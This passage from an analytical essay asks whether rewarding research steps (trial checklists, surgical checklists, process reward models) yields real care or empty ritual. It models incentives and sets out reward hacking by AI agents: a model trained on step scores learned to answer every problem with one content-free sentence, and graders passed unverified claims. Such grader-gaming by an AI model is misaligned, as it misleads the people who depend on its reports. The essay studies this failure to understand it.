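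The unchanged share of trials at high risk suggests that conduct stayed the same, but it isn't conclusive either. When authors report more, some trials that would have been rated unclear are rated high risk instead. If conduct improved at the same time, the two changes could cancel out. Someone would have to question the investigators or look at the trials' records to find out whether conduct changed.

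Across fields, researchers have improved more at generating random sequences than at concealing them. In the trials Vinkers and colleagues examined, the estimated risk of bias fell by 18 points for sequences and 12 for concealment. *Quality assessment of reporting of randomization, allocation concealment, and blinding* reviewed 3,159 trials of traditional Chinese medicine. In Chinese journals, the share reporting an adequate method of randomisation rose sharply between 1993 and 2007, with no clear increase for concealment or blinding. In foreign journals, all three rose. *Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials* covered trials from the Gulf states and found a significant improvement in random sequences between 1990 and 2018, but not in concealment or blinding.

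There are two plausible explanations. Researchers may have adopted the easy precaution and skipped the difficult one, since free software can generate a random sequence in seconds, while concealing it requires someone outside the clinic to hold the list. Or they may have copied the phrase "computer-generated random numbers" from other papers without considering what the method is for. A researcher could generate the sequence, print it, and leave it where the doctor enrolling patients can read it. She would have followed the method she reports, but the doctor could still choose who gets the drug. That would be a ritual in the same sense as the sample-size calculation made after recruitment. The trends can't show how often this happens.

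### Do full reports come from sound studies?

Full reporting might still be a useful sign of good conduct, even if checklists don't improve conduct. Tikka and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on occupational health trials, looking only at how they reported randomisation and allocation. Papers on trials with a low risk of bias reported 61% of the required items, compared with 28% where the risk was high and 21% where it was uncertain. Papers reported 52% of the items in journals that required CONSORT and 21% in other journals.

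Part of the link between reporting and risk comes from how reviewers rate trials. As Tikka and colleagues explain, reviewers can rate a trial as high risk based on a single admission that nobody concealed the assignments. To rate it as low risk, they need information about both the random sequence and its concealment. A trial with a short methods section will therefore rarely get a low rating, however well the researchers ran it. The figure of 28% is also imprecise, because only 17 of the papers described high-risk trials.

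*A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Zambonin Mazzoleni, Bergna and colleagues, 2024) compared 131 osteopathy trials with the whole CONSORT checklist. Trials with a low risk of bias in their randomisation scored higher than high-risk ones on the methods items, as one would expect, but they also scored about 20 points higher on the title and abstract and 37 points higher on the results. Reviewers don't need a good abstract to judge randomisation, so these differences are somewhat harder to explain away. They suggest that some teams are more careful about everything, including how they write.

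In the same study, lower risk went with fuller reporting in four of the five areas that the reviewers rated, but lower overall risk went with less complete reporting. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues attribute this to the rating system, in which one serious problem can determine the overall rating. The result is even harder to interpret because their regression included the overall rating alongside the five ratings that determine it, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide.

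If careful teams write fuller reports, a full report that nobody required is evidence of care. Once a journal makes every item compulsory, less careful teams have to write full reports too, so a full report becomes a weaker sign of care. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The requirement would improve how studies are conducted only if reporting the items, or expecting to report them, led researchers to work differently.

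The experiments in the *PLOS ONE* trial were finished before the email arrived, so the checklist could not have changed how they were done. But an author who had to admit in 2013 that she had not blinded her measurements might well blind them in her next experiment, if only to avoid admitting it again. Neither the trial nor the Nature study followed laboratories to their next projects. A better test would give the checklist to a random half of researchers while they were still planning their experiments, then inspect both groups' records. Without such a test, the claims that checklists improve the quality of research and that they leave it unchanged are equally poorly supported.

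### Making faults visible

Defenders of CONSORT can argue that it was meant to improve the reporting of trials, not the trials themselves. *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions* reports that people who combined trial results in the early 1990s often couldn't tell from the published reports whether a trial was biased. Some of the people involved in founding Cochrane helped to write the checklist. A paper that discloses a flaw in how its trial was run is a success for a reviewer, because she can give the trial less weight or leave it out.

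This is a good reply, and it changes what should count as a ritual. A reporting item exists to inform the reader, so authors who told readers of the Nature journals that they had not used blinding were using the checklist properly, while authors who sent *PLOS ONE* a form full of page numbers for papers that left out most of the items were not. The objection applies with more force to anyone who treats a well-reported study as a well-conducted one. For example, a funder who ranked animal studies by how well they reported the four key items could give the top score to a laboratory that reported using no randomisation or blinding. To and colleagues warn against equating good reporting with good conduct, and add that even a perfect report would not make the trial perfect.

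The defence also depends on authors telling the truth about things readers can't see, and it is weakest when the fault is an omission. Suppose researchers register a trial of a depression treatment with symptoms at twelve weeks as the main outcome. They also measure sleep, anxiety, days off work and two other outcomes. If the treatment does nothing and the six outcomes are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The researchers can then present that outcome as the main one and, as CONSORT requires, define it, explain how they measured it and justify the statistical test.

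CONSORT also requires authors to report changes to their outcomes, but anyone who has switched outcomes has a reason to leave that item out, and readers can't tell from the omission whether anything changed. Among the Covid-19 trials, 84% of papers properly defined their outcomes and 89% gave a registration number, but only 13% gave any information about departures from the protocol. Some of the rest will have had no departures to report. *Inadequate Reporting in Randomized Trials*, an editorial, cites a study that found biased reporting of outcomes in trials of antipsychotic drugs, and undisclosed changes to the analysis have caused the same problem in preregistered psychology studies. A checklist can make authors supply the registration number, but an editor still has to look up the entry and compare it with the paper, which will often reveal a switched outcome.

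## Why would rewarding steps produce ritual?

Authors who returned the checklist to *PLOS ONE* without improving their papers had done what the journal asked of them. The argument that such rewards tend to produce ritual has four premises:

1. A research step is useful mainly because of the judgement that goes into it.
2. The person or model grading the step sees mostly its form.
3. Carrying out the form alone takes less work than carrying it out with judgement.
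4. Researchers choose the cheaper version if it still earns credit, or competition favours the researchers who happen to use it.

If all four conditions hold, a grader who rewards a step will mostly get the form of the step without the substance. How often they hold depends on how large the reward is, how much effort the work takes, and how well the grader can tell form from substance.

### When does careful work pay?

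Suppose a researcher earns r each time the grader credits a step. The grader credits a thoughtful version with probability d1 and a ritual version with probability d2, and the two versions cost her c1 and c2. On average she gains r × d1 − c1 from the thoughtful version and r × d2 − c2 from the ritual. If she cares only about the reward, she will do the step with thought only if

r(d1 − d2) > c1 − c2.

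Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has to do a sample-size calculation. It takes four hours if she reads earlier trials to find a plausible effect, and one hour if she copies the customary one. Reviewers accept 98% of careful calculations and 93% of copied ones. The extra three hours raise her chance of credit by five percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if she values credit at more than 3/0.05, or 60 hours of her time. Copying is better than skipping the calculation if she values credit at more than about 1.1 hours. If she values it at between 1.1 and 60 hours, she will do the step as a ritual and copy the customary effect.

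A reviewer who dislikes a calculation usually asks the author to revise it, so by copying she is much more likely to lose an afternoon to rewriting than to lose the paper. Sixty hours can therefore still matter, even though a published paper can be worth months of work.

Better graders make a large difference. If reviewers accepted only half of the copied calculations, careful work would be the better choice once credit was worth about 6 hours. A larger reward also helps, but only if d1 is greater than d2, which is not always the case. For example, if Pogo had thought about his two identical averages, he would have left out the significance test, and an examiner with a list of required steps might have marked him down. In that situation, raising the reward makes thoughtful work less attractive.

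The condition also leaves out the wish to get things right. A researcher who would gladly spend three hours making sure her study is large enough will do the calculation properly regardless of what reviewers notice. Many researchers are like this, so the argument can't rest on self-interest alone.

A grader's mistakes don't produce ritual by themselves either. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training AI models with unreliable graders, concludes that right answers spread as long as the grader passes them more often than it passes wrong ones. By that rule, a grader that passed 98% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones would be good enough, though learning would be slow. Some experiments are consistent with this. In one set of training runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on unit tests, which check whether a program works, fell only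 from 0.89 to 0.87 when the grader's error rates in both directions rose from 5% to 30%, though the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong answers that passed a lax set of tests did not become more common during training, although the rewards mistakenly given to code with real bugs were concentrated on particular tasks.

These results are reassuring about noise, but the mathematical analysis doesn't account for wrong answers that take less work to produce. The ritual version of a step does take less work. In the example above, the thoughtful calculation earns credit more often but still loses to the ritual one because it takes three more hours.

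### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists have studied a closely related problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Opponents of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

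In their model, a worker divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If she is indifferent to risk, and does at least some of the unmeasured work without being paid extra for it, the best bonus for an hour of the measured task is

B₁ − k × B₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task. The number k is how many hours of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work.

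Suppose an hour spent documenting an experiment is worth 1 unit to a funder, and an hour spent looking for its weaknesses is worth 3. If each extra hour of documentation takes half an hour away from looking for weaknesses, the best bonus for an hour of documentation is 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5. The funder should discourage documentation even though it is useful. If it takes away only 0.2 hours, the best bonus is 0.4. But documentation might help researchers find weaknesses, because writing down each decision makes them notice the doubtful ones. If each hour of documentation adds the equivalent of 0.2 hours of looking for weaknesses, the best bonus rises to 1.6, which is more than the documentation is worth by itself. The case for rewarding steps depends on most research steps being like this, and some probably are.

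The model can also explain why an employer might offer no bonus at all. A homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which she can measure, and to pay attention to detail, which she can't. Without any attention to detail, the job is worthless to her. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail, so he will follow her instructions. If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, he has a reason to put all his time into speed. The effect is this extreme because the contractor takes no pride in careful work. Real contractors and researchers often do, so a small bonus may not change their behavior much.

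Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to a second worker on a fixed wage. A laboratory could pay a data manager for complete records and leave the scientists on a salary. This is harder when the measurable part and the judgement belong to the same task. In a sample-size calculation, one person could do the arithmetic and another could choose the effect size, but the presence of the arithmetic wouldn't show whether the effect size was chosen well.

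Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory to AI agents. They prove that an agent with limited resources whose training makes it respond to the evaluation will put too little effort into aspects of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every pair interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects of quality to evaluate, and one with 20 has 210. An evaluator who adds two checks per tool would cover 36% of them with 10 tools and 19% with 20. The argument is purely theoretical, and its main result assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another. The result therefore doesn't apply to a researcher whose documentation helps her think, a case in which Holmstrom and Milgrom would raise the bonus.

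### How poor methods spread without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, model how research methods can spread without self-interest. They simulated 100 laboratories whose members never cheat and never change their methods in response to incentives. Methods spread because successful laboratories produce more students, who then found their own laboratories.

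Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Effort makes research slower. At each time step, a laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Effort also prevents false positives. A laboratory with power W detects a true effect with probability W, and wrongly finds an effect where there is none with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W) × e).

Every laboratory starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which together give a false-positive rate of 5%. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result for a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table, calculated from these formulas, compares three laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

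| Effort | Studies begun per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The laboratory that makes the least effort publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one. Some of this advantage comes from working faster, but most of it comes from false positives.

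After each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the top earner among them founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran this for a million steps, 50 times for each setting. When they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell sharply and false discoveries multiplied. When they fixed effort and let power vary, laboratories evolved until every test came out positive.

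They also tried to stop the decline with replication. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what a new result earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and they earned the most and founded the new laboratories.

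Gigerenzer based his view of researchers as strategic players on this work, but nobody in the simulation acts strategically. A student could learn a poor method from an honest supervisor, believe in it, and pass it on. Sincere belief and career incentives are therefore compatible, since selection can favour whichever sincere beliefs help people publish.

The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not that science works this way. For evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, dating from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24%, with no sign of improvement. The simulation does not itself predict small samples, because "power" in it covers a laboratory's whole way of finding positive results, including analyses chosen after seeing the data. A separate model by Higginson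 and Munafò does predict them. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* reports that, in this model, researchers do best for their careers by chasing new results with studies that have only 10% to 40% power.

The decline also depends on Smaldino and McElreath's assumption that laboratories draw hypotheses at random, which means that care never helps a laboratory to publish. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort also improve the choice of hypotheses. In their main example, a laboratory that makes no effort picks true hypotheses 1% of the time, and one that makes the greatest effort approaches 25%. High effort could then survive without any replication.

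Suppose a careful laboratory confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 4% of false ones. If a quarter of its hypotheses are true, 23% of its studies give positive results. If only 1% of its hypotheses are true, about 5% do. A careful laboratory that stops thinking about what to test therefore loses most of its papers. But Stewart and Plotkin found that the low-effort state remained stable too. The laboratories in their model also change only in small steps. A laboratory that jumped to accepting every hypothesis would publish more than any careful laboratory, and a researcher can make that jump quickly by copying someone else's bad habits.

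### Did journals reward steps or results?

Smaldino and McElreath's simulation rewards laboratories for positive results, which is a form of outcome evaluation. Journals also favored significant results for much of the history of significance testing. A defender of step rewards can therefore argue that psychology's problems came from rewarding a bad outcome, and that the remedy is to reward sound steps. The best example for this argument is Registered Reports, which journals accept on the basis of a sound plan, whatever the results.

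She is right about much of this history. If journals required only that researchers run the test, researchers would have little reason to try several analyses until one was significant. People do perform part of the null ritual for its own sake, as Pogo did, but the incentive for p-hacking came from rewarding significance.

Even if journals published every result, positive or negative, careless laboratories in the simulation would keep some advantage, because careful work is slower. The three laboratories in the table would publish about 62, 76 and 100 papers per 100 steps, so the most careless one's advantage would shrink from nearly ninefold to 1.6-fold. Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or less effort produces more papers.

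The simulation also comes close to rewarding a step. Its journals publish every replication, whatever the result, and the laboratory receives half the reward it would get for a new finding. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description without first looking at the original code. Most of the results matched, but the original program contained an error that stopped a laboratory's own tendency to replicate from affecting its success. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and their overall conclusions still held.

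With the error fixed, replication spread until almost every study was a replication, after about 730,000 steps, and then declined again. Not counting penalties for failed replications, a laboratory with an effort of 75 earns about 31 points per 100 steps from replications and 8 from new hypotheses, so replication spread at first. But a replication earns the same however carelessly the laboratory does it, and careless ones take less time. Kohrt and colleagues concluded that effort fell at first because selection favoured low-effort replications. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research earned more than replication.

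The simulation can show only that this could happen, because its designers assumed that nobody checks how careful a replication is. The historical cases are more useful if we sort them by what earned the reward.

| Case | What earned the reward | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | Including the step | Printed intervals but seldom interpreted them |
| Preregistration badges | Declaring that a plan existed | Filed plans, some of them very vague, and seldom disclosed every change |
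| The *PLOS ONE* checklist | Returning the form | Returned it but changed little in their papers |
| Significance tests | Including the step and getting a significant result | Tested out of habit, ran small studies and tried several analyses |
| Feynman's rat experiments | Finding out something new about rats | Left out the precautions |
| Registered Reports | Following a plan that reviewers had approved | Published far fewer positive results |

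The intervals, badges and checklist are the best historical evidence for the argument, because authors could earn the reward whatever their results were. But nobody looked closely at how well authors had done these steps. The rat experiments support the other side, since researchers dropped a valuable precaution when they weren't rewarded for it. Registered Reports also reward steps, and they seem to work better than the badges, perhaps because reviewers read the plans. The history is therefore evidence against rewarding steps that nobody examines, but much weaker evidence about rewarding steps in general.

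### Steps that work without thought

The first premise is false for some steps. When a central office assigns patients to treatments, the clerk who reads out the assignment doesn't need to understand why it's done that way. Even if she thinks the procedure is pointless, the doctor still can't choose who gets the drug. The trial's designers did the thinking when they set up the office, so the step works as long as she performs it.

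Some research steps do their job even if the person performing them doesn't know what they are for. Examples include having a central office assign participants to groups and having a technician replace the names on blood samples with codes before anyone measures them. Rewarding such steps makes sense if the grader can confirm that they took place. If an author lies about a central office making the assignments, for example, the grader can discover this by checking the office's records. A sample-size calculation is different because somebody has to judge what size of effect is plausible.

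Many procedures contain both kinds of step, and doctors disagree about whether one of them works at all.

### The surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist meant to improve communication within surgical teams and make care more consistent. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Some items, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut, protect the patient whatever the staff are thinking, but others, such as discussing what might go wrong, help only if people speak up and listen.

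Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. After that, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

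Someone who accepts the argument about ritual would say that Ontario's hospitals ticked off the checklist because they were rewarded for ticking it. Urbach and colleagues suggest that inadequate adherence may explain the result. They note that, apart from the original study, the only studies to find such large benefits combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some educational programme or special intervention. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they reported. But a hospital that recorded checklists nobody had read out was misreporting. Ritual would require a team to go through the items without paying attention, and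 the Ontario data can't distinguish that from misreporting.

Urbach and colleagues report that at one hospital in the Netherlands, which recorded whether each checklist was complete, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Those patients had 77% lower odds of death than patients had before the hospital introduced the checklist. Compared with that same period, the odds were no lower for patients whose checklist was partly completed, and 57% higher for patients who had no checklist. Leaving out a checklist can't easily make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. More likely, staff skipped it for the sickest patients and completed it for patients who were going to do well anyway, so the lower odds are not strong evidence that completing it saves lives.

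Ontario's result is also less negative than it looks. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out a fall close to the near-halving in the original study, but if the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations. Ontario's hospitals were also fairly safe already, and 61% of the operations were on patients who didn't stay in hospital, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In a reply published by Longwoods, a group that included people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that the study would harm patients.

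Both studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, and neither assigned it at random. In the original study, staff may have worked more carefully just because they knew researchers were watching. We would expect Ontario's figures if surgical teams had turned the checklist into a ritual, but also if it had never helped as much as the original study suggested.

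## How would a research agent learn to perform rituals?

How a research agent works depends mostly on its training, since it has no career to protect and won't skim a checklist because it is tired. Developers typically train a model to predict text, including many research papers, then train it to imitate selected examples of good work, and finally reward it for scoring well with a grader. An agent could learn rituals at each stage, and a grader that learned about research from the same papers might not detect them.

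### Imitating published papers

To predict the next word of a methods section, a model has to learn what such sections usually contain. It will learn to follow "we expected a medium-sized effect" with 80% power and a number of participants. But the paragraph doesn't show whether the researchers calculated that number from the effect they expected or chose the effect size to justify a number they already had. So the model can learn to write the calculation without learning when to do it.

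Papers also leave out much of the judgement behind them. A methods section for Young's rat experiment would have mentioned the sand in the corridor, but probably not how he found out that paint and chemicals weren't enough. Researchers who discover halfway through a study that their data can't answer the question seldom publish anything. A model's training data will therefore contain far more papers with a full set of robustness checks than accounts of researchers stopping a study for this reason.

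The same training data also includes statistics textbooks and essays by critics such as Gigerenzer. So a model may be able to explain what a sample-size calculation is for and still start with a sample size and pick assumptions that justify it when asked to write a methods section.

The closest experimental evidence on imitation comes from school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) describes a language model trained to copy people's worked solutions. Another model saw only five worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two models got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with right answers, human reviewers found a faulty step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's.

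The readers often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, imitation passed on some sound reasoning. This makes sense for school problems, because a worked solution shows nearly all the reasoning it needs, but a research paper shows much less of its reasoning.

### Copying work that looks rigorous

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a research agent, these are often trajectories, which are complete records of its plans, code and results on a task. The developer has the agent attempt many tasks, keeps the best trajectories and trains the agent to produce more like them. When nobody can check the conclusions, the developer is likely to keep the trajectories that look most rigorous.

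Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 trajectories are careful and 80 are ritual. A reviewer keeps 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the ritual ones. The new training set has 18 careful trajectories and 48 ritual ones, so the careful share rises from 20% to 27%. But suppose the agent stopped early in half of the careful trajectories because the data couldn't answer the question, and the reviewer rejects those ten as incomplete. If the reviewer keeps 90% of the other ten, only 9 of the 57 trajectories in the new set are careful, or 16%. The careful share falls even though the reviewer prefers careful work whenever the agent finishes it.

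Selection can work well when the grader recognises good steps. In another comparison, Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained a model on the one that a grader scored highest. People found a faulty step in 5.5% of that model's solutions with right answers, compared with 12.4% for a model trained on every solution with the right answer. The grader was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with whether the answers were right.

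### Rewarding steps in mathematics

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its work, usually through a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label the steps of 75,000 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, producing 800,000 labels. They then used a process reward model to choose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems. It picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, more often than a grader trained on final answers or a vote for the most common answer.

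OpenAI announced the work in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which argued that process supervision encourages a model to follow a "human-approved process". In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI said it was "unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math". Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on those scores, so it could not adapt to the grader.

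In one of the problems that people labelled, the goal is to find a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. With x as the numerator, the solution starts from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and continues with 5x = 2(3x − 7) and 5x = 6x − 14. If the last line had been 5x = 6x − 7, anyone who knew algebra could have spotted the mistake by looking at the line before.

A control in an experiment is much harder to judge that way. Suppose researchers inject some mice with a drug for anxiety and others with salt water, to rule out an effect of the injection itself. Any grader would approve of this control, but it doesn't rule out an effect of noise if the treated mice live on a quiet upper shelf and the others live beside a noisy door. The grader can detect this problem only with information about where the cages stood, which the report may not include.

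Mathematical solutions are also easier to grade by their steps, because a solution with no wrong step is right. Lightman and colleagues could therefore judge a solution by looking for its first mistake. A study can also fail because of a step nobody took, such as swapping the cages around, which leaves the grader with no step to mark as wrong.

The other advantage is having an answer key. Lightman and colleagues concentrated their labelling on "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, whose wrong final answers showed that the process reward model that graded them had scored them too highly. If an agent writes a convincing report with a wrong conclusion that nobody can check, its developers have no such signal that the grader scored it too highly. Lightman and colleagues expected that answers would not stay easy to check in more complex domains.

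Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a faulty step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the result that people see. Their example was a system that manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

### One training update

Reinforcement learning differs from copying good examples because the agent also learns from its low-scoring attempts. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm converts each score r into an advantage:

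advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then raises the probability of whatever the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of whatever it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage.

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent whether a tutoring programme raised pupils' exam results. The grader uses a method rubric, a list of ten equally weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met, such as justifying the statistical test and reporting robustness checks. In one of four attempts, the agent finds a fatal confound, another difference between the groups that could explain the whole result.

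| What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Found that every school with the programme, and no other school, had also changed its head teacher that year. Reported this and stopped. | 0.4 | −1.34 |
| Missed the change of head teachers and compared average results | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| Missed it, but justified the test and discussed standard limitations | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Missed it, but met all ten criteria | 1.0 | 1.34 |

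The average score is 0.7. The scores differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the advantages. The algorithm applies one advantage to the whole report, so it discourages the check that uncovered the problem along with the decision to stop. It most encourages the report that met every criterion and drew a conclusion the data can't support.

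The update would be the same even if the scores had been nearly equal. Scores of 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so small gaps produce small updates, but those updates still put the useful report at a disadvantage.

A better rubric could fix this example by counting only the criteria that still applied once the agent had found the problem. The useful report might then earn 1.0 and have an advantage of about 0.90. But unless somebody checked the claim, an agent could also earn full marks by claiming to find a fatal problem in any dataset.

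### What models learned from step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. In one run, scores from the process reward model Skywork rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training it had been 0.246, so 43% of the improvement came from the wording. The rest survived rephrasing, but probably little of it came from better mathematics either, because the model got so few of its training problems right.

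A second run used a process reward model called Qwen, which looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached 1.0 and the share of right answers fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake because it makes no claim about the problem.

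These runs are a severe test. The model was so small that it could solve very few of the problems at first, which left training little good work to reinforce. A more capable model might have found real solutions that scored just as well. Still, this was ordinary training, and nobody designed it to attack the graders.

How developers combine the step scores also matters. Many reinforcement learning methods add up the rewards that follow each action. Suppose a model writes three planning steps that score 0.5 each, then six solving steps that average −0.3. Its total is −0.3, but it would have earned 1.5 by stopping after planning. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in mathematics, where a model learned to write out thoughts about the problem without ever solving it.

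Letting the worst step determine the score of the whole solution gave much better results. Models trained this way did about as well as models rewarded for right answers, with only 30% as many training steps. The best model received 10% of its rewards for right final answers. These results are good evidence that step rewards can teach useful work.

But scoring by the worst step only stops a model from gaining by adding easy steps. The model can still avoid mistakes by writing very little. Tiwari and colleagues were scoring solutions by their worst step in the run where the model ended up writing a single empty sentence. Cheng and colleagues also saw models cut their answers to one step or none, and proposed remedies. Rewarding some right answers helps with this too, but in research nobody may know the right answers.

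### Graders that learned from the same papers

The graders in these experiments had learned to judge mathematics, but a grader for research would probably learn partly from published papers, like the agent it grades. If "computer-generated random numbers" appears in thousands of accepted trial reports, a model trained on them may learn to write the phrase and to give credit for it without looking for any sign that the researchers concealed the assignments.

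An agent's habits matter, as does the extra effort that careful work takes. If a grader gives a thoughtful step and a ritual one the same score, GRPO favours neither, and the agent will tend to keep writing whichever it wrote before. So an agent that learned the ritual version from papers will tend to keep using it, even if the reward never favoured it.

Adding more graders helps less when they share the same mistakes. If each of three graders has a 30% chance of passing an empty step, and their mistakes are independent, all three will pass it 2.7% of the time. If they all learned the same mistake from the same papers, they could all pass it as often as 30% of the time. Human reviewers trained in the same null ritual have this problem too, but a journal can at least ask someone from another field.

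### A grader that runs the code

The nearest evidence on research graders comes from data analysis. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models, built for general reasoning, on agents that write code to analyse data. When used to pick the best of up to 16 attempts at a task, none of the three did better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

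The process reward models missed what Qiu and colleagues call silent errors, in which the code runs normally but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre-wide risk zone around proposed roads on a deforestation map and saving the image. The zone was not on the map, but the step was marked correct. A grader that reads only the code and the message "successfully saved" can easily make this mistake.

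The general models also penalised useful exploration. An agent opening an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the real names. The models often gave such steps low scores even when the agent went on to reach the right answer. An agent trained on those scores would learn to avoid anything that might produce an error, which would make it worse at research.

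Qiu and colleagues built a process reward model, DataPRM, to avoid both problems. Before scoring a step, it can run its own code on the data and use other models to examine images and documents, so it can check whether the zone is on the map. It gives 1 to a sound step that advances the work, 0.5 to an error that produces useful feedback and that the agent can correct, and 0 to an error from which the agent can't recover. Another language model assigned the scores used to train DataPRM. People checked 100 of these scores and agreed with 86.

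The table shows how often each method chose a successful attempt when it had 16 to choose from.

| Method | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 23.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a much larger mathematics grader | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| The agent's own model, used as a grader | 24.4% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 25.6% | 40.9% |

DataPRM beat majority voting by 2.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The first gain, on ScienceAgentBench, amounts to only two of the 78 tasks used. DataPRM's special features each added about a point on DABStep. But DataPRM did better as the number of attempts grew from 4 to 16, while the mathematics grader did slightly worse, probably because it had more chances to pick a wrong attempt that looked right.

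The third row counts against the worry about shared training, because the same model did the work and graded it, and still chose better than majority voting did. Agents and graders with similar training don't necessarily share every blind spot, at least when the tasks have definite answers.

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a smaller agent with GRPO. The agent scored 78.7% on one test of data analysis and 64.8% on another, better than an agent trained only on final answers, whose scores stopped improving earlier. But half of the reward still depended on the final answer, and whenever DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the answer key, they replaced that score. The result supports adding step rewards to checked answers, but it can't show whether step rewards would work without them.

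### Rewarding sound method

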